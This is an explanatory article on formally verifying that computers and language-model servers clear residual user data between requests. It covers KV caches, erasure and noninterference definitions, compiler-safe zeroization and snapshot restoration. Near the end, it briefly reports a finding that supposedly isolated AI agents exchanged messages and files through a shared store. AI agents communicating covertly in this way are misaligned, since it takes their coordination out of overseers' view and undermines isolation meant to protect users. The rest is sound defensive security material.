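# Formal verification of state reset in secure computing hardware and model-serving software

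## What state reset is and where a model server keeps state

A state reset is an operation meant to remove every effect of earlier work on a computer system's later behaviour. Systems that serve many parties in turn need one because the memory and processors that handle one party's data later handle the next party's. Data from earlier work that is still stored after the reset is called residual state. Chip designers and operating-system researchers have tried to prove mathematically that a reset leaves no residual state, or that any it leaves is harmless. Some builders of language-model servers now attempt similar proofs. This kind of proof is called formal verification.

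### The path of one request

Suppose a user sends a medical question to a chat service. The prompt travels encrypted to a load balancer, a machine at the edge of the provider's network that spreads requests over many servers. In many services this machine also decrypts the prompt, so it briefly holds the readable text. It doesn't have to keep the text, but one troubleshooting session can leave thousands of users' requests in such a machine's logs, according to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 post introducing the company's private AI service.

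The request then reaches the serving software. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces its path through vLLM, an open-source serving engine, as the code stood in August 2025. A server process turns the text into tokens (the numbered word fragments that the model reads), attaches an identifier, a timestamp and the user's settings, and picks the engine with the shortest queues. It sends all this over a socket to the engine process, where a thread puts it on a queue. The prompt now exists as text and as token numbers, in more than one process. These copies can remain in memory after the reply is sent, because programs ordinarily mark released memory as free without overwriting it. Larger installations spread the data further. In Alibaba's production engine, described in *RTP-LLM* (2026), the front end also sends the prompt's length and its cache keys to a separate component that chooses where the request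 will run.

Inside the engine, a scheduler keeps a record of each request and moves the request from a waiting queue to a running queue. It also cuts the prompt into chunks of 16 tokens and computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each full chunk together with the previous chunk's hash. vLLM stores each hash in an index alongside the chunk's token numbers, so anyone who can read the index and has the model's tokenizer can read the prompt. Entries can remain in the index after the request ends.

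The graphics processor (GPU) does the model's arithmetic and holds the largest store of request data, the KV cache. For each token, every attention layer of the model computes a key vector and a value vector, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. The engine keeps these vectors in the cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. It adds the vectors for the whole prompt during the first phase, prefill, and those for each new token during decode, the phase that generates the reply. *SMetric* (2026) reports that the cache for a single 128,000-token request on Qwen3-32B takes up about 32 GB, or roughly a quarter of a megabyte per token.

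*KVGUARD* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how an engine reserves one large GPU buffer for this memory, divides it into fixed-size blocks and uses a table to map each request to its blocks. The engine keeps the buffer between requests and reuses the blocks. When a reply ends, vLLM returns the request's blocks to a queue of free blocks without erasing the vectors in them. With prefix caching, which vLLM switches on by default, the index entries also stay, so that a later request beginning with the same tokens can reuse the blocks. The engine drops an entry only when it needs the block for something else, and even then the old vectors remain until new ones overwrite them. *KVGUARD* also documents a bug in which an engine counted a block as computed without having loaded it, and the next request read the block's previous contents as its own context.

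KV caches soon fill GPU memory. *Vesta* (2026) reports 10 GB for one 64,000-token request on another model, Hy3. Production systems therefore also keep KV caches in the main memory of the same machine or of others. Alibaba's engine adds a remote cache and a file system. Some operators run prefill and decode on different machines and pass the vectors between them through a cache service. Clearing only the GPU would leave all of these copies in place.

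The GPU worker also fills smaller buffers with input tokens, positions, sampling settings and logits, the scores the engine uses to pick the next token. vLLM removes a finished request from the worker's batch record when it prepares a later step, so a request that ends just before a quiet period can remain there. The server converts the generated tokens to text, passes the text through an output queue and a socket, and sends it out with a usage count.

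Policy determines what the logs hold afterwards. OpenAI offers business customers a "Zero Data Retention" setting that keeps their content out of its abuse-monitoring logs, but some endpoints and features may still store application state with the setting on. Apple built its own server nodes without a general-purpose logging mechanism, and only pre-specified types of log entries and metrics can leave them.

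### Weights, request data and caches

Descriptions of this machinery differ depending on whether they refer to the language model or to the server around it. *SMetric* states that the model keeps no state across requests, which is why an AI agent has to send its whole history again each time. *Simple is Better* (2026), a work on scheduling, calls serving stateful because it is describing the server.

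The model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, should persist. The engine loads them when it starts, and ordinary requests only read them. A reset that erased them would force the server to reload them before answering any request. A reset should clear the data from each request: the prompt, the reply, the queue entries and the contents of the GPU buffers. Caches persist by design because recomputing their contents takes time.

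The KV cache is awkward because it holds request data but functions as a cache. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open design for private model serving, cites earlier work that reconstructed prompts from cached vectors, and it requires a server to wipe its KV entries before the response leaves. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead presents an engine that keeps cached pages after a request has ended, and proves that every retained entry equals, bit for bit, what the model would compute afresh from the same tokens. A later user therefore gets the same answer as with an empty cache, although the earlier user's data is still in memory. A claim that "nothing carries over" can mean either that earlier data has been erased or that it does not change later answers, so a reader has to find out which.

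### Who needs a clean state

Users with private prompts have the most obvious interest in state reset. Apple explains that a service like its own cannot rely on end-to-end encryption as a messaging service can, because a model can work only on unencrypted text. Apple requires that no personal data remain after the response, whether in logs or for debugging. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) add in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that deletion has to happen in software, since no cryptographic protocol can force a server to delete what it has already decrypted. They also queried Apple's service between December 2025 and early March 2026 and found that its responses did not depend on earlier requests. This test covers only outputs, so a server that secretly stored every prompt could also pass it.

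Makers of devices that hold keys have a different reason to reset state. In *Notary*, Athalye, Belay and colleagues (2019) studied hardware wallets, small devices that store cryptocurrency keys and sign payments. At the time, the Ledger wallet ran its 84 approved applications, 55 of them from outside developers, on one shared chip. A mistake in configuring its memory protection let one application read 16K of another's memory. Athalye and colleagues wanted a shared device to be as safe as a separate device for each application, so their design resets the whole chip that runs applications before starting the next application.

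Some operators must be able to reproduce an answer. Qin and colleagues note that the same prompt can produce different logits under different server conditions, which prevents an operator from reproducing a request's result without recreating the load and cache history under which it first ran. The logits differ because floating-point sums depend slightly on the order of addition, and GPU programs often choose that order based on their current workload, which includes other users' requests. The same discrepancy causes problems in reinforcement learning, where the probabilities recorded while a model generates text should match those computed later in training.

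### State beneath the software

Programs cannot directly access much of a processor's state. An instruction-set specification defines the registers and instructions that software may use, but not microarchitectural state, such as the contents of caches, the branch predictor's record of past jumps, or values left in the circuit that decodes instructions. Athalye and colleagues point out that the specification of RISC-V, an open instruction set, leaves even most of the visible registers undefined after a reset. A processor can therefore conform to its specification and still come out of reset holding the previous program's data.

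Engineers reason about such leftovers using the circuit's register-transfer level (RTL) description, which specifies its registers and the logic that updates them on each clock cycle. This description includes hidden registers as well as visible ones, so a proof about a reset can cover them all.

State can also leak without anybody reading it. Suppose a law firm submits a long draft contract, and a stranger then sends the same opening pages to the same server. If the server reuses the cached prefix, it skips most of the prefill, and the stranger's first token arrives sooner. The stranger learns that somebody already sent that text, without receiving any of the firm's data. This is a timing channel, a leak that reveals a secret through how long an operation takes.

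Cloud providers put further layers between customers. A hypervisor runs several virtual machines on one computer and keeps them apart. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes how, in Amazon's cloud, one small component of the hypervisor controls all access to the virtual machines' memory, processor registers and devices. A trusted execution environment guards against the provider as well. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes it as an isolated environment that encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only for computation. A hypervisor that copies this memory gets ciphertext. NVIDIA's H100 extends the protection to GPUs. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* adopts a definition of confidential computing that also requires attestation, a signed hardware report of which software is running.

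None of this deletes data. The software inside the protected environment works on unencrypted data and must clear it itself, so *OpenPcc* lists non-retention as a requirement separate from encryption. Athalye and colleagues also object that these environments typically give weak protection against leaks through microarchitectural state.

### What formal verification adds

Formal verification starts from a mathematical model of the system. For a chip, this can be a function that takes the inputs and the current contents of every register and returns the registers' contents one clock cycle later. The specification is a formula about that model, for instance that two copies of the chip with different contents always end a reset with the same contents. The proof shows that the formula holds for every starting state and every input that the model allows, and a computer program checks the proof.

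Testing tries only some of those cases. The chip that Athalye and colleagues verified has 128 KB of memory, or 1,048,576 bits, so the memory alone can start in 2 to the power of 1,048,576 different states, far more than any test campaign can try. Tests of model servers can also mislead. Qin and colleagues compared logits bit for bit in 784 pairs of runs that differed only in how the server batched, split or cached the work. With a vLLM mode designed to make results independent of batching, the logits matched in all 784 pairs on Llama3.1-8B, but in only 209 on Gemma3-4B with the same attention software. A tester who stopped after Llama3.1-8B would have wrongly concluded that the mode always produces matching logits.

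However, a proof covers only the properties in its specification. Qin and colleagues admit that an engine that always returned zeros would satisfy their definition of determinism.

Formal verification uses several kinds of tools, often in combination. Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of numbers. If a register holds an unknown x, then after an instruction that adds one it holds x + 1. At a branch, the tool follows both sides and records the condition for each. The result is a formula that describes many runs at once. Athalye and colleagues execute a circuit symbolically, one clock cycle at a time.

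An SMT solver, such as Z3, checks whether any values satisfy a formula about numbers and bits. Engineers use it to search for violations of a property. For example, they can test an instruction that sets an 8-bit register to zero by checking whether two copies of the register with unknown contents can still differ after the instruction runs. The solver proves that they cannot. If the instruction clears only the lowest four bits, the solver returns a counterexample, such as 16 in one copy and 0 in the other. On a hard formula, the solver may run out of time before it reaches a result.

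With a proof assistant such as Isabelle/HOL, people write the proof and the software checks each step against the rules of logic. This takes far more labour, but it suits statements about systems that run indefinitely, which have to be proved by induction, showing that if the property holds now, it still holds after the next request. Verus, which Qin and colleagues used for their engine, lies in between. Programmers write the properties and proof hints next to their Rust code, and a solver fills in the remaining steps.

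Every such proof rests on assumptions. The trusted computing base consists of what the proof assumes and anything else that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. Saidi names the Rust compiler and the hardware among the assumptions behind Amazon's proofs. For example, if a function ends by overwriting a key with zeros, an optimising compiler may remove the overwrite because no later code reads that memory. The key would then remain in memory even though a proof about the source code would still be valid.

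The size of this base varies widely. The talk slides for *Notary* (2019) give about 4,000 lines of code, most of them device drivers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* includes every component, from the firmware through the host and guest operating systems to the application code, for the version of its service that runs on Google's servers with NVIDIA GPUs.

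## Writing down what a clean state means

A proof about a reset begins with a formula, and engineers can choose from several that differ in how much leftover data they allow. Each formula uses a function R, which takes the machine's state before a reset and returns its state afterward. A state is the contents of every register and memory cell. If one customer's work would leave the machine in state s and another's would leave it in state t, the next customer starts from R(s) or R(t), depending on whose work ran before the reset.

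### From equal states to permitted differences

Deterministic start is the strictest of the properties:

> For all states s and t, R(s) = R(t).

The reset always ends in the same state, whatever the machine held before, and that state need not be all zeros. Athalye and colleagues also write the property as the existence of a state f such that R(s) = f for every state s, where R is the whole reset procedure. The two versions are equivalent, but to use the version with f, an engineer has to write out the final value of every register. On the researchers' chip, R consists of one clock cycle with the reset wire on, then a fixed number of cycles in which start-up code clears whatever the wire left. It is safe to start another program only after the last of these cycles.

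That program then starts from the same state whether program A, another program or none ran before it, so A's secrets cannot leak to it and nothing A did can corrupt it. Some hardware cannot meet this standard. Athalye and colleagues give the example of a counter that records the processor's cycles over its lifetime and survives a reset. Programs can read the counter but not write to it, so no start-up code can bring two different counts to the same value.

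Rejecting such a chip is right, since the next program can read the count. In other cases deterministic start rejects a harmless design. OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, has an input buffer that only an outside device can fill, so software cannot clear it. If the buffer always returns zero when it is empty, no program can ever read the old contents. Moroze (2021), in *Kronos*, a thesis on verifying part of that chip, therefore defined a weaker property, output determinism:

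> For all states s and t, and every finite sequence of inputs i, out(R(s), i) = out(R(t), i).

Here out(q, i) is what the machine outputs after it starts in state q and receives the inputs i. Old data may stay in the machine and move between registers, as long as it never changes an output. Deterministic start implies output determinism because a digital circuit's next state and output depend only on its present state and input, so two copies that start in the same state and receive the same inputs stay in the same state and produce the same outputs.

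The order of the words in such a formula matters. Moroze's version states that for every sequence of inputs there is an output Ω such that, for every starting state, the machine produces Ω. An engineer might instead write that for every starting state there is an output Ω that the machine produces. That is true of any deterministic machine, including one that prints the previous user's key, so a proof tool would accept it.

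Noninterference is more general, because it applies to any two parties, not only those on either side of a reset. Two states s and t are related, written s ~ t, when they look the same to a chosen observer. The states include any secret inputs the other parties are about to supply. Noninterference requires that if s ~ t, the observer sees the same things in the runs from s and t. Hunt and Sands (2008), in *Just Forget It*, add that if one run finishes, the other must too, since a program could otherwise reveal a secret by hanging. If the observer knows nothing about the state before the reset and sees every output after it, the requirement becomes output determinism.

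Taken literally, noninterference forbids too much. Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, point to password checking, where the reply "wrong password" depends on the secret password. A specification has to permit this flow, which makes it a declassification. One way to write the permission uses a function D that returns exactly the information the system may release:

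> For all states s and t, if s ~ t and D(s) = D(t), then the observer sees the same in both runs.

For the password check, D returns whether the guess was right. The formula compares only runs that agree on this answer, so a system that satisfies it reveals nothing more to the observer. The property becomes weaker as D returns more, and if D returns the whole secret, every deterministic system satisfies the formula.

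Refuting any of these properties requires comparing two runs. A single run that ends with a 1 is enough to refute the claim that a register holds 0 after every reset, but refuting R(s) = R(t) takes two runs with different endings. In their slides, Athalye and colleagues draw these runs as two worlds, one where the secret is 0 and one where it is 1, that pass through the same steps. A verification tool likewise uses an SMT solver to check whether two copies of the system can differ. For output determinism, it also feeds both copies the same later inputs.

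A tool can also execute one copy symbolically and check whether the result depends on the symbols for the old state. Those symbols can appear in the result without affecting it, so looking for them is not enough. In an example from Moroze, the output after one clock cycle is "if valid, then (if valid, the new input, otherwise the old data), otherwise 0". The output never comes from the old data, because the valid signal would have to be on and off at once. Moroze leaves this check to the solver, because the expressions for a real circuit are far too large to read.

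### A machine with three bits

A simple example is a machine with only three bits, r, c and v. Programs can read and write r freely. Bit c stores a value that arrives from outside, and v records whether that value is fresh. A reset sets r and v to 0 and leaves c unchanged.

Before a reset, the machine can be in any of eight states. Afterward, (r, c, v) can be either (0, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0), so deterministic start fails. Any two pre-reset states that differ in c are a counterexample.

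The machine satisfies output determinism if we add two rules. First, a program that reads c gets the stored bit if v is 1, and gets 0 if v is 0. Second, v can change from 0 to 1 only in a step that overwrites c with new input. To prove this, we take two copies of the machine just after a reset, with different values in c, and give both the same inputs. We must then show that the copies have the same r and v at every step, and the same c whenever v is 1.

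The claim holds immediately after the reset, when r and v are 0 in both copies. Suppose it holds at some later step. If the next input overwrites c, both copies store the same new bit and set v to 1. Otherwise, c and v keep their values. A program may write to r, but it has read the same values in both copies and so writes the same bit. The claim therefore holds at the next step and, by induction, at every later step. Every read of c returns either 0 or a bit that arrived after the reset. The old bit may stay in the machine for hours, but no program can learn its value. Moroze's thesis contains a similar but larger machine, with an eight-bit data register in place of c.

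If the designer removes the check on v, a request for c always returns the stored bit. The first read after a reset then returns what the previous program left there, so one bit leaks at each reset. At 1,000 resets a second, that is up to 1,000 bits a second, enough to leak a 256-bit key in about a quarter of a second. This rate requires the earlier program to put a new secret bit into c before every reset and the later program to read it before new input arrives.

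Even the faulty machine satisfies a specification that allows it to release enough information. Suppose the specification lets the machine release c, so that D(s) = c. The formula then compares only runs that had the same c before the reset, and those runs produce the same outputs. A tool would report the property as proved, although the machine still has the same leak.

### Data that is gone and data that has no effect

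Output determinism allows the old bit to remain in the machine, but a user may want it removed. *Language-Based Information Erasure* (Chong and Myers, 2005) proposed policies under which a program must erase information or make it less accessible, and treats this as the counterpart of declassification. *End-to-End Enforcement of Erasure and Declassification* (Chong and Myers, 2008) describes declassification as weakening the confidentiality of information and erasure as strengthening it. A policy in their style has the form "level a until a condition holds, then level b". For example, the payment program might be able to read a card number until the payment completes, after which nobody can. The programmer must state the condition, which can be any property of the computation.

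Hunt and Sands address a smaller problem with a simpler definition. A program erases a variable x to level b if, for any two starting states that differ only in x, the final memories look the same to every observer except those at level b or above. In their first example, a program adds 1 to a counter y and then sets the card number to 0, which erases the card number. If the program instead adds 1 to y only when the card is a Visa card, it doesn't erase the card number, because y still carries information about it.

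They also proved that a program that satisfies noninterference erases x to level b if and only if it would still satisfy noninterference with x labelled level b from the start. A method for checking noninterference can therefore also check erasure.

Their definition compares memories, whereas output determinism compares outputs. For an observer who can see every register, the three-bit machine with its check on v fails to erase c, even though c does not affect any output. The difference matters if someone later gains access that the model did not include. Hunt and Sands motivate erasure with breaches of a payment system that happen after a transaction ends. A thief who copies the system's memory a week later never uses its outputs, so a theorem about outputs does not protect the customer. Erasure also limits the harm from bugs. If the engine had overwritten its blocks with zeros after each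 request, the cache bug that Cheong and colleagues documented would have produced wrong answers but revealed nobody's prompt.

Conversely, overwritten data can still have an effect, as the Visa counter shows. Askarov, Moore and colleagues, in *Cryptographic Enforcement of Language-Based Information Erasure*, describe a messaging program that displays a message, saves a compressed copy and then overwrites the original. The program cannot reliably erase the storage that holds the copy, so anyone who reads the copy later can recover the message. They propose encrypting data before storing it and deleting the key when the data should disappear, which leaves the ciphertext in place.

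Whether encrypted data counts as erased depends on what the observer has seen. Del Tedesco, Hunt and Sands (2011), in *A Semantic Hierarchy for Erasure Policies*, consider a system that XORs a secret with a random key of the same length and then overwrites the key. If a stored bit is 1, either the secret bit was 1 and the key bit 0, or the secret bit was 0 and the key bit 1. An attacker who sees only the final memory cannot tell which, but one who also saw the key arrive can work out the secret. Del Tedesco and colleagues say data is logically erased when, to a given observer, the system behaves as if it had physically erased the data. Physical erasure is a separate problem. Solid-state drives, for instance, copy data around to spread wear, and their erase routines can miss some copies.

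A clean-state requirement must specify either the memory that data must be gone from or the outputs that the data must not affect. Qin and colleagues define those outputs as the model's answers.

### What the specifier has to decide

In lecture slides, Chong defines an information-flow property by a model of the computation, a model of the attacker, and the conditions under which information may flow. A reset specification needs all three, and a careless choice in any of them can produce a true theorem that is useless to the person whose data is at stake.

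The specifier has to decide which observers to consider. Moroze assumes an attacker who runs any code after the reset and controls all of the chip's input and output pins, but does not measure its power consumption, radiation or sound. For a model server, the candidates include the next user, someone who watches the network, an administrator with a debugger, and whoever reads the logs. If the specifier considers only the next user and counts only the text of replies as output, a server that saves every prompt in a permanent log can still satisfy the specification, because the log does not count as output.

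The specifier also has to define which states the proof compares. Deterministic start covers all pairs of states, including pairs with different model weights, so a server that keeps its weights through a reset violates it. The specifier can restrict the comparison to states with the same weights, but each such restriction removes cases from the proof. If the formula covers only states in which every queue is empty, the theorem doesn't apply to a server that resets after a crash with requests still waiting.

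A specification may or may not count timing as part of the output. Moroze compares outputs cycle by cycle, so a secret that delays a signal by one cycle violates output determinism. A specification for a serving engine might compare only the tokens in the reply. In the example of the law firm's contract, the stranger receives the same tokens whether or not the firm's prefix is in the cache, so the theorem holds even though the timing channel remains. To rule out the channel, the specifier has to include each token's arrival time in the output, and the engine will then probably fail to meet the specification.

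The definition of a clean state must also specify how to treat random choices. A language model usually samples its tokens, so two runs can differ for reasons unrelated to earlier users. One solution is to treat the random numbers as an input and give both runs the same ones. Del Tedesco and colleagues instead define secrecy by what an attacker can rule out. This covers systems whose behaviour varies, but it ignores probabilities. For example, a server could output the previous user's secret bit 99 times out of 100 and the opposite bit otherwise. An observer can't rule out either value after a single output, so the server meets the definition even though it reveals the secret almost every time.

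Most services also have to let some information through for logs, billing or a shared cache. An overview by the research project Mobius sorts such permissions by what information the system releases, who releases it, and where in the system and when the release happens. A specification can easily cover one of these and omit another. For example, a rule that only the logging module may release request data restricts where the release happens but not what is released, so a module that writes out entire prompts complies with it. For billing, D could return the number of tokens. Two prompts with the same number of tokens must then lead to identical invoices.

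Del Tedesco and colleagues use a ticket machine that takes credit cards to show how precise such a permission can be. If the machine may log the last four digits, the policy is that the attacker must not be able to tell apart cards with the same last four digits. In a variant, the customer chooses whether the machine may keep the digits. In another, the machine never keeps them for one strict brand of card, and customers with other cards have a choice. This erasure rule itself leaks information, because an entry with four digits also reveals that the card was not of the strict brand.

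Small permitted releases also add up. If D returns the answer to one guess at a four-digit PIN, an attacker with unlimited guesses can find the PIN in at most 10,000 tries, even though the theorem still holds. A shared cache that reveals whether it already contains a given opening likewise lets an attacker test a guess with each request. The specifier has to limit the number of answers as well as the content of each.

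Finally, the specification must define when a request has finished. Hunt and Sands tie the lifetime of an input to a block of code. For example, a program that reads a card number and then runs the block must have erased the number by the time the block ends. They show a payment server that sets its card variable to 0 after every transaction but leaves the processed payment, which contains the card number, in another variable until the next customer's payment replaces it. vLLM's batch record can similarly hold a finished request until a later step. A specification that treats a request as finished only when the next one arrives would accept both, however long the server sits idle.

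Askarov and colleagues let a program set a condition variable to mark when data must be erased, and consider an attacker who begins to watch after that point. If the program never sets the variable, the requirement to erase never takes effect. For example, a server might set it only after sending the last token. If a user closes the connection halfway through a reply, the server may never set the variable. The prompt then stays in memory, and the erasure theorem still holds because its condition was never met. The specifier also needs a theorem that every request eventually sets the variable, including requests that fail or that the user abandons.

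## Choosing how to clear each kind of state

Once a specification states which data must be gone and by when, an engineer has to find every place that holds the data and choose a way to clear each one. The table covers the main places that hold such data on a server that answers model requests. Its last column gives an observation that would show the clearing had failed.

| Place | A way to clear it | A sign that clearing failed |
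|---|---|---|
| Processor registers | Overwrite them before the routine that handled the secret returns | A register still holds part of a key or prompt when the routine returns |
| Main memory | Have the operating system zero each page before another process gets it, and keep sensitive pages out of swap files | A new process finds non-zero bytes in a page that it has never written |
| Process heap | End the process, or restore a snapshot from before the first request | A memory dump from after the reply contains text from the request |
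| GPU memory | Overwrite the request's KV cache blocks and the smaller work buffers | A block on the free list still contains old vectors |
| Connection pools | Close any connection whose request did not finish | A reply carries another user's identifier |
| Temporary files | Give each request its own directory and delete it afterwards, or encrypt the files and discard the key | A later request can open a file that it did not create |
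| Logs | Leave request content out, or encrypt it under a key with an expiry date | A search finds request text after the deletion deadline |
| Outside stores that a tool-using model writes to | Give each request its own credentials and storage area, and delete the area through the store's own interface | A later request can read an entry from an earlier one |

Main memory and the process heap have separate rows because different software recycles them. The operating system normally fills a page of memory with zeros before giving it to another process. Within one process, the memory allocator passes freed pieces of the heap from one request to the next without involving the operating system, so nothing zeroes them.

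To look for several of these signs, a tester can put a long random string in a request, wait until the server should have cleared it, and then search memory, disks and logs for the string. Finding it proves that data survived, but not finding it proves much less, because the search would miss text stored as token numbers, key and value vectors or compressed data.

Resetting the server cannot clear data stored outside it. A model that calls tools may write to a database or shared folder that somebody else runs, and a later request may read that data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files through a shared store.

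### Power cycling

Switching a machine off for long enough clears all its volatile state, including hidden registers that programs cannot refer to. Athalye and colleagues warn that this state takes minutes to decay, so someone who restarts the machine quickly can still read some of it, which is known as a cold boot attack. Using a chip's reset pin clears less state, because the pin clears only the minimum that the chip needs to restart.

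Power cycling doesn't clear disks, logs or external stores, and it takes the server out of service while it reboots and reloads the model. It is also hard to prove that power cycling clears memory, because the charge in memory cells decays at a rate that varies with temperature and from chip to chip. An RTL description doesn't specify how long a cell keeps its charge, so the proof would have to assume a safe waiting time.

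Athalye and colleagues therefore clear most of their chip in software. The reset procedure takes 180,342 clock cycles, or less than 10 milliseconds, mostly to clear the main memory.

### Overwriting

Overwriting clears only the addresses that the engineer lists, so it misses any copy the engineer doesn't know about. Waiting for later work to replace the old data is unsafe. *High-assurance zeroization* (Arranz Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments from 2005 in which data stayed in memory for days or weeks, even across reboots. It also quotes a rule from the Common Criteria, a certification standard for security products, that requires a product to overwrite a key in volatile memory and then read the memory back to check the overwrite.

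Even when the programmer has listed the right address, the compiler may delete the write. Howard's *When scrubbing secrets in memory doesn't work* gives a short C function that fills a password buffer with zeros just before it returns. The compiler treats these writes as "dead stores", meaning that nothing later reads them, and removes them. *Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful* (Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues, 2017) describes removing dead stores as a widely used optimisation that makes programs smaller and faster. According to Arranz Olmos and colleagues, the paper also showed that common compilers remove the wiping code in NSS, a widely used cryptographic library.

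A compiler that deletes the zeros is correct by the usual definition, because the compiled program still has the same input-output behaviour as the source. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) call dead store elimination the best-known case of a compiler that is correct but insecure. A proof of compiler correctness can therefore show that a theorem about the source program's outputs also holds for the compiled program, but it can't show this for a theorem about erasure.

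Programmers can stop the compiler from removing the write that clears memory by declaring the memory volatile, which tells the compiler to preserve every access, or by calling the wiping function through a pointer that the compiler cannot resolve. The C standard also defines a function, memset_s, that compilers must not remove, but it is an optional part of the standard, and Arranz Olmos and colleagues found no mainstream compiler that supported it in 2023.

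Keeping the write that erases a secret can still leave other copies of the secret in memory. In libsodium, a cryptographic library, the outer function for the ChaCha20 cipher wipes the structure that contains the key. But by then an inner function has copied that structure, including the key, into sixteen local variables on the stack, the memory area where functions keep their working data. The code never wipes these variables. Arranz Olmos and colleagues wrote a small program with an ordinary memory bug and exploited the bug to recover the key. They found the same flaw in OpenSSL. Maintainers of both libraries acknowledged the finding but did not consider it a vulnerability, since neither library claims to protect against someone who can read the stack afterwards.

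A programmer could wipe every local variable in every function and still miss some data. Arranz Olmos and colleagues compiled a routine for X25519, a key-exchange method, whose declared variables take up 328 bytes. The compiler reserved as much as 464 bytes of stack for it. Some of the difference is padding, but most of it holds saved registers and intermediate values that have no name in the source code, so the programmer cannot refer to them to wipe them. None of the eleven cryptographic libraries in the survey cleared everything. The browser project Servo publishes documentation for zeroize, a Rust library for wiping secrets, that describes the library's stack clearing as "best effort" and advises users with stricter needs to inspect the compiled program.

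### Verified zeroization in Jasmin

Arranz Olmos and colleagues made the Jasmin compiler do the clearing. Jasmin is a language for cryptographic code, and its developers have proved in the proof assistant Coq that the compiler preserves a program's behaviour. Two restrictions of the language make complete clearing possible. Outside code can enter a Jasmin program only through functions marked for export, so control returns to the caller at a definite point. Functions also cannot call themselves, directly or through others, so the compiler can calculate in advance the maximum stack space any call will use.

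The compiler lays out each function's stack space and adds up the sizes along every chain of calls. In one example, an exported function needs 8 bytes and calls another that needs 16, so the compiler places three eight-byte writes of zeros at the end of the exported function. It adds these writes after the passes that remove useless code, and it can also clear registers and processor flags. Because it clears the whole stack area, nobody has to decide which values are secret.

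In simplified form, the theorem about memory is:

> After the call, every address outside the memory that the source program can use holds either its value from before the call or 0.

The call therefore leaves no new data in memory that the caller did not already own. To prove this, the researchers had to show that the steps after the insertion preserve the clearing, and that earlier steps never make the program write outside the predicted stack area, since the clearing code does not reach beyond it. They also tested the result by filling the stack area with pseudo-random bytes, calling each function in a Jasmin library and checking that only zeros remained.

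The theorem doesn't cover the function's arguments or results, which belong to the caller. On a model server, it could apply to the temporary values created while a routine decrypts a prompt. The routine returns the decrypted prompt to the serving software, which must clear it by some other means. The operating system can also copy memory to disk when memory runs short, which Linux programs can prevent by calling mlock. Hibernation copies memory to disk too, and Arranz Olmos and colleagues expect security-critical systems to disable it.

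Timing leaks also complicate clearing, because a processor guesses which way a branch will go and runs ahead. An attacker who influences the guess can make the processor temporarily skip a clearing loop. The compiler can add an instruction that stops the processor from running ahead, or generate code that writes the zeros without a loop. The researchers argue that either choice protects against this attack, but they have not checked this in Coq.

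Clearing the stack takes little time. The Kyber768 encryption routines use 15 to 20 KB of stack, which takes roughly 400 to 600 clock cycles to clear. With straight-line clearing, every Kyber operation measured slowed by less than 2%. The relative slowdown is larger for very short operations. Authenticating a 128-byte message with Poly1305 took 172 cycles without clearing, 184 with straight-line clearing and 228 with a loop.

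The method is still in use. *Module Jasmin.Riscv_stack_zeroization*, from OCaml's documentation for the compiler's 2026.03.0 release, lists clearing code for RISC-V processors, which the 2023 version did not support. The method would not transfer easily to a serving engine, because engines use Python and C++ libraries that allocate memory as they run and allow functions to call themselves. A compiler generally cannot calculate in advance how much memory such a program will use.

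### Destroying an encryption key

If the server encrypts data before storing it, it can later destroy the key instead of overwriting the data, as Askarov and colleagues proposed. This single deletion makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in places where overwriting is unreliable, such as worn blocks in a solid-state drive, backups and other machines.

Cryptographic erasure doesn't work on data in use, because a GPU computes on unencrypted vectors. Destroying a key can erase KV cache entries on a disk or a remote cache server, but not the ones that the model is reading. The server must also encrypt every write and decrypt every read, although the deletion itself overwrites only a few dozen bytes. If all of a day's logs share a key, the operator cannot erase one user's entries without losing everyone else's.

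To verify the method, an engineer has to prove that the server never stored the data unencrypted and that no copy of the key survives. Libsodium fails at the second task. The proof also assumes that nobody can break the cipher, now or later, because an attacker may keep the ciphertext for years.

### A fresh process or virtual machine for each request

When a process ends, the operating system takes back its memory and closes its files and connections. This discards everything in the heap, the stack and the libraries at once, so the engineer doesn't need a list of the process's variables. Temporary files, logs and data in outside stores may remain. The next process also runs on the same caches and branch predictor, and it receives clean GPU memory only if the driver clears it.

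The main drawback of restarting to clear state is the start-up time. On serverless platforms, which run a customer's small program whenever a request arrives, each program has its own container, an isolated environment for a group of processes. *Groundhog* (Alzayat, Mace and colleagues, 2023) puts the time to start a container at several seconds when done naively and hundreds of milliseconds with the best techniques. Half of the programs on Microsoft's platform finish within 900 milliseconds, and a quarter finish within 100. Platforms therefore keep a container running and send it one request after another, so a bug can carry one user's data into the next user's reply.

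An older technique starts the program once and then forks, or copies, the process for every request. The Apache web server can isolate client sessions this way. A fork initially shares its memory with the original process, and the operating system copies a page only when one of them writes to it, so the first write to each page slows the request. The technique also fails for multithreaded programs, including the usual environment for running JavaScript.

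When the state belongs to a process, the proof must show that the operating system zeroes every page it reuses. For a virtual machine, the proof must show the same of the hypervisor. Either claim is smaller than one about an entire application, and a single proof covers every program that runs on that operating system or hypervisor.

### Restoring a snapshot

Restoring a snapshot avoids most of the start-up work by returning a used process to the state it had before its first request. Alzayat and colleagues built Groundhog to do this for serverless functions on ordinary Linux, without changes to the functions or the kernel.

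Groundhog starts the function and calls it once with dummy input so that the function loads the libraries it needs. It then pauses the process and copies its memory and registers into a separate manager process. The Linux kernel then marks every page that the function changes. After each real request, the manager forwards the reply, pauses the function and compares its memory layout with the snapshot. The manager removes new memory regions, puts back missing ones, clears the stack, and restores the changed pages and the registers. It holds the next request until the restore is complete.

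Restoration takes little work because functions change little of their memory. Across 58 test programs, the median function modified 3.3% of its pages, and the median restoration took 3.7 milliseconds. Restoration happens after the reply, so users rarely notice it on a lightly loaded server. The median increase in response time was 1.5%, and the increase was at most 7% for 95% of the programs. On a saturated server, each restoration delays the next request. The median loss of throughput was 2.5%, but the loss reached 49.6% at the 95th percentile.

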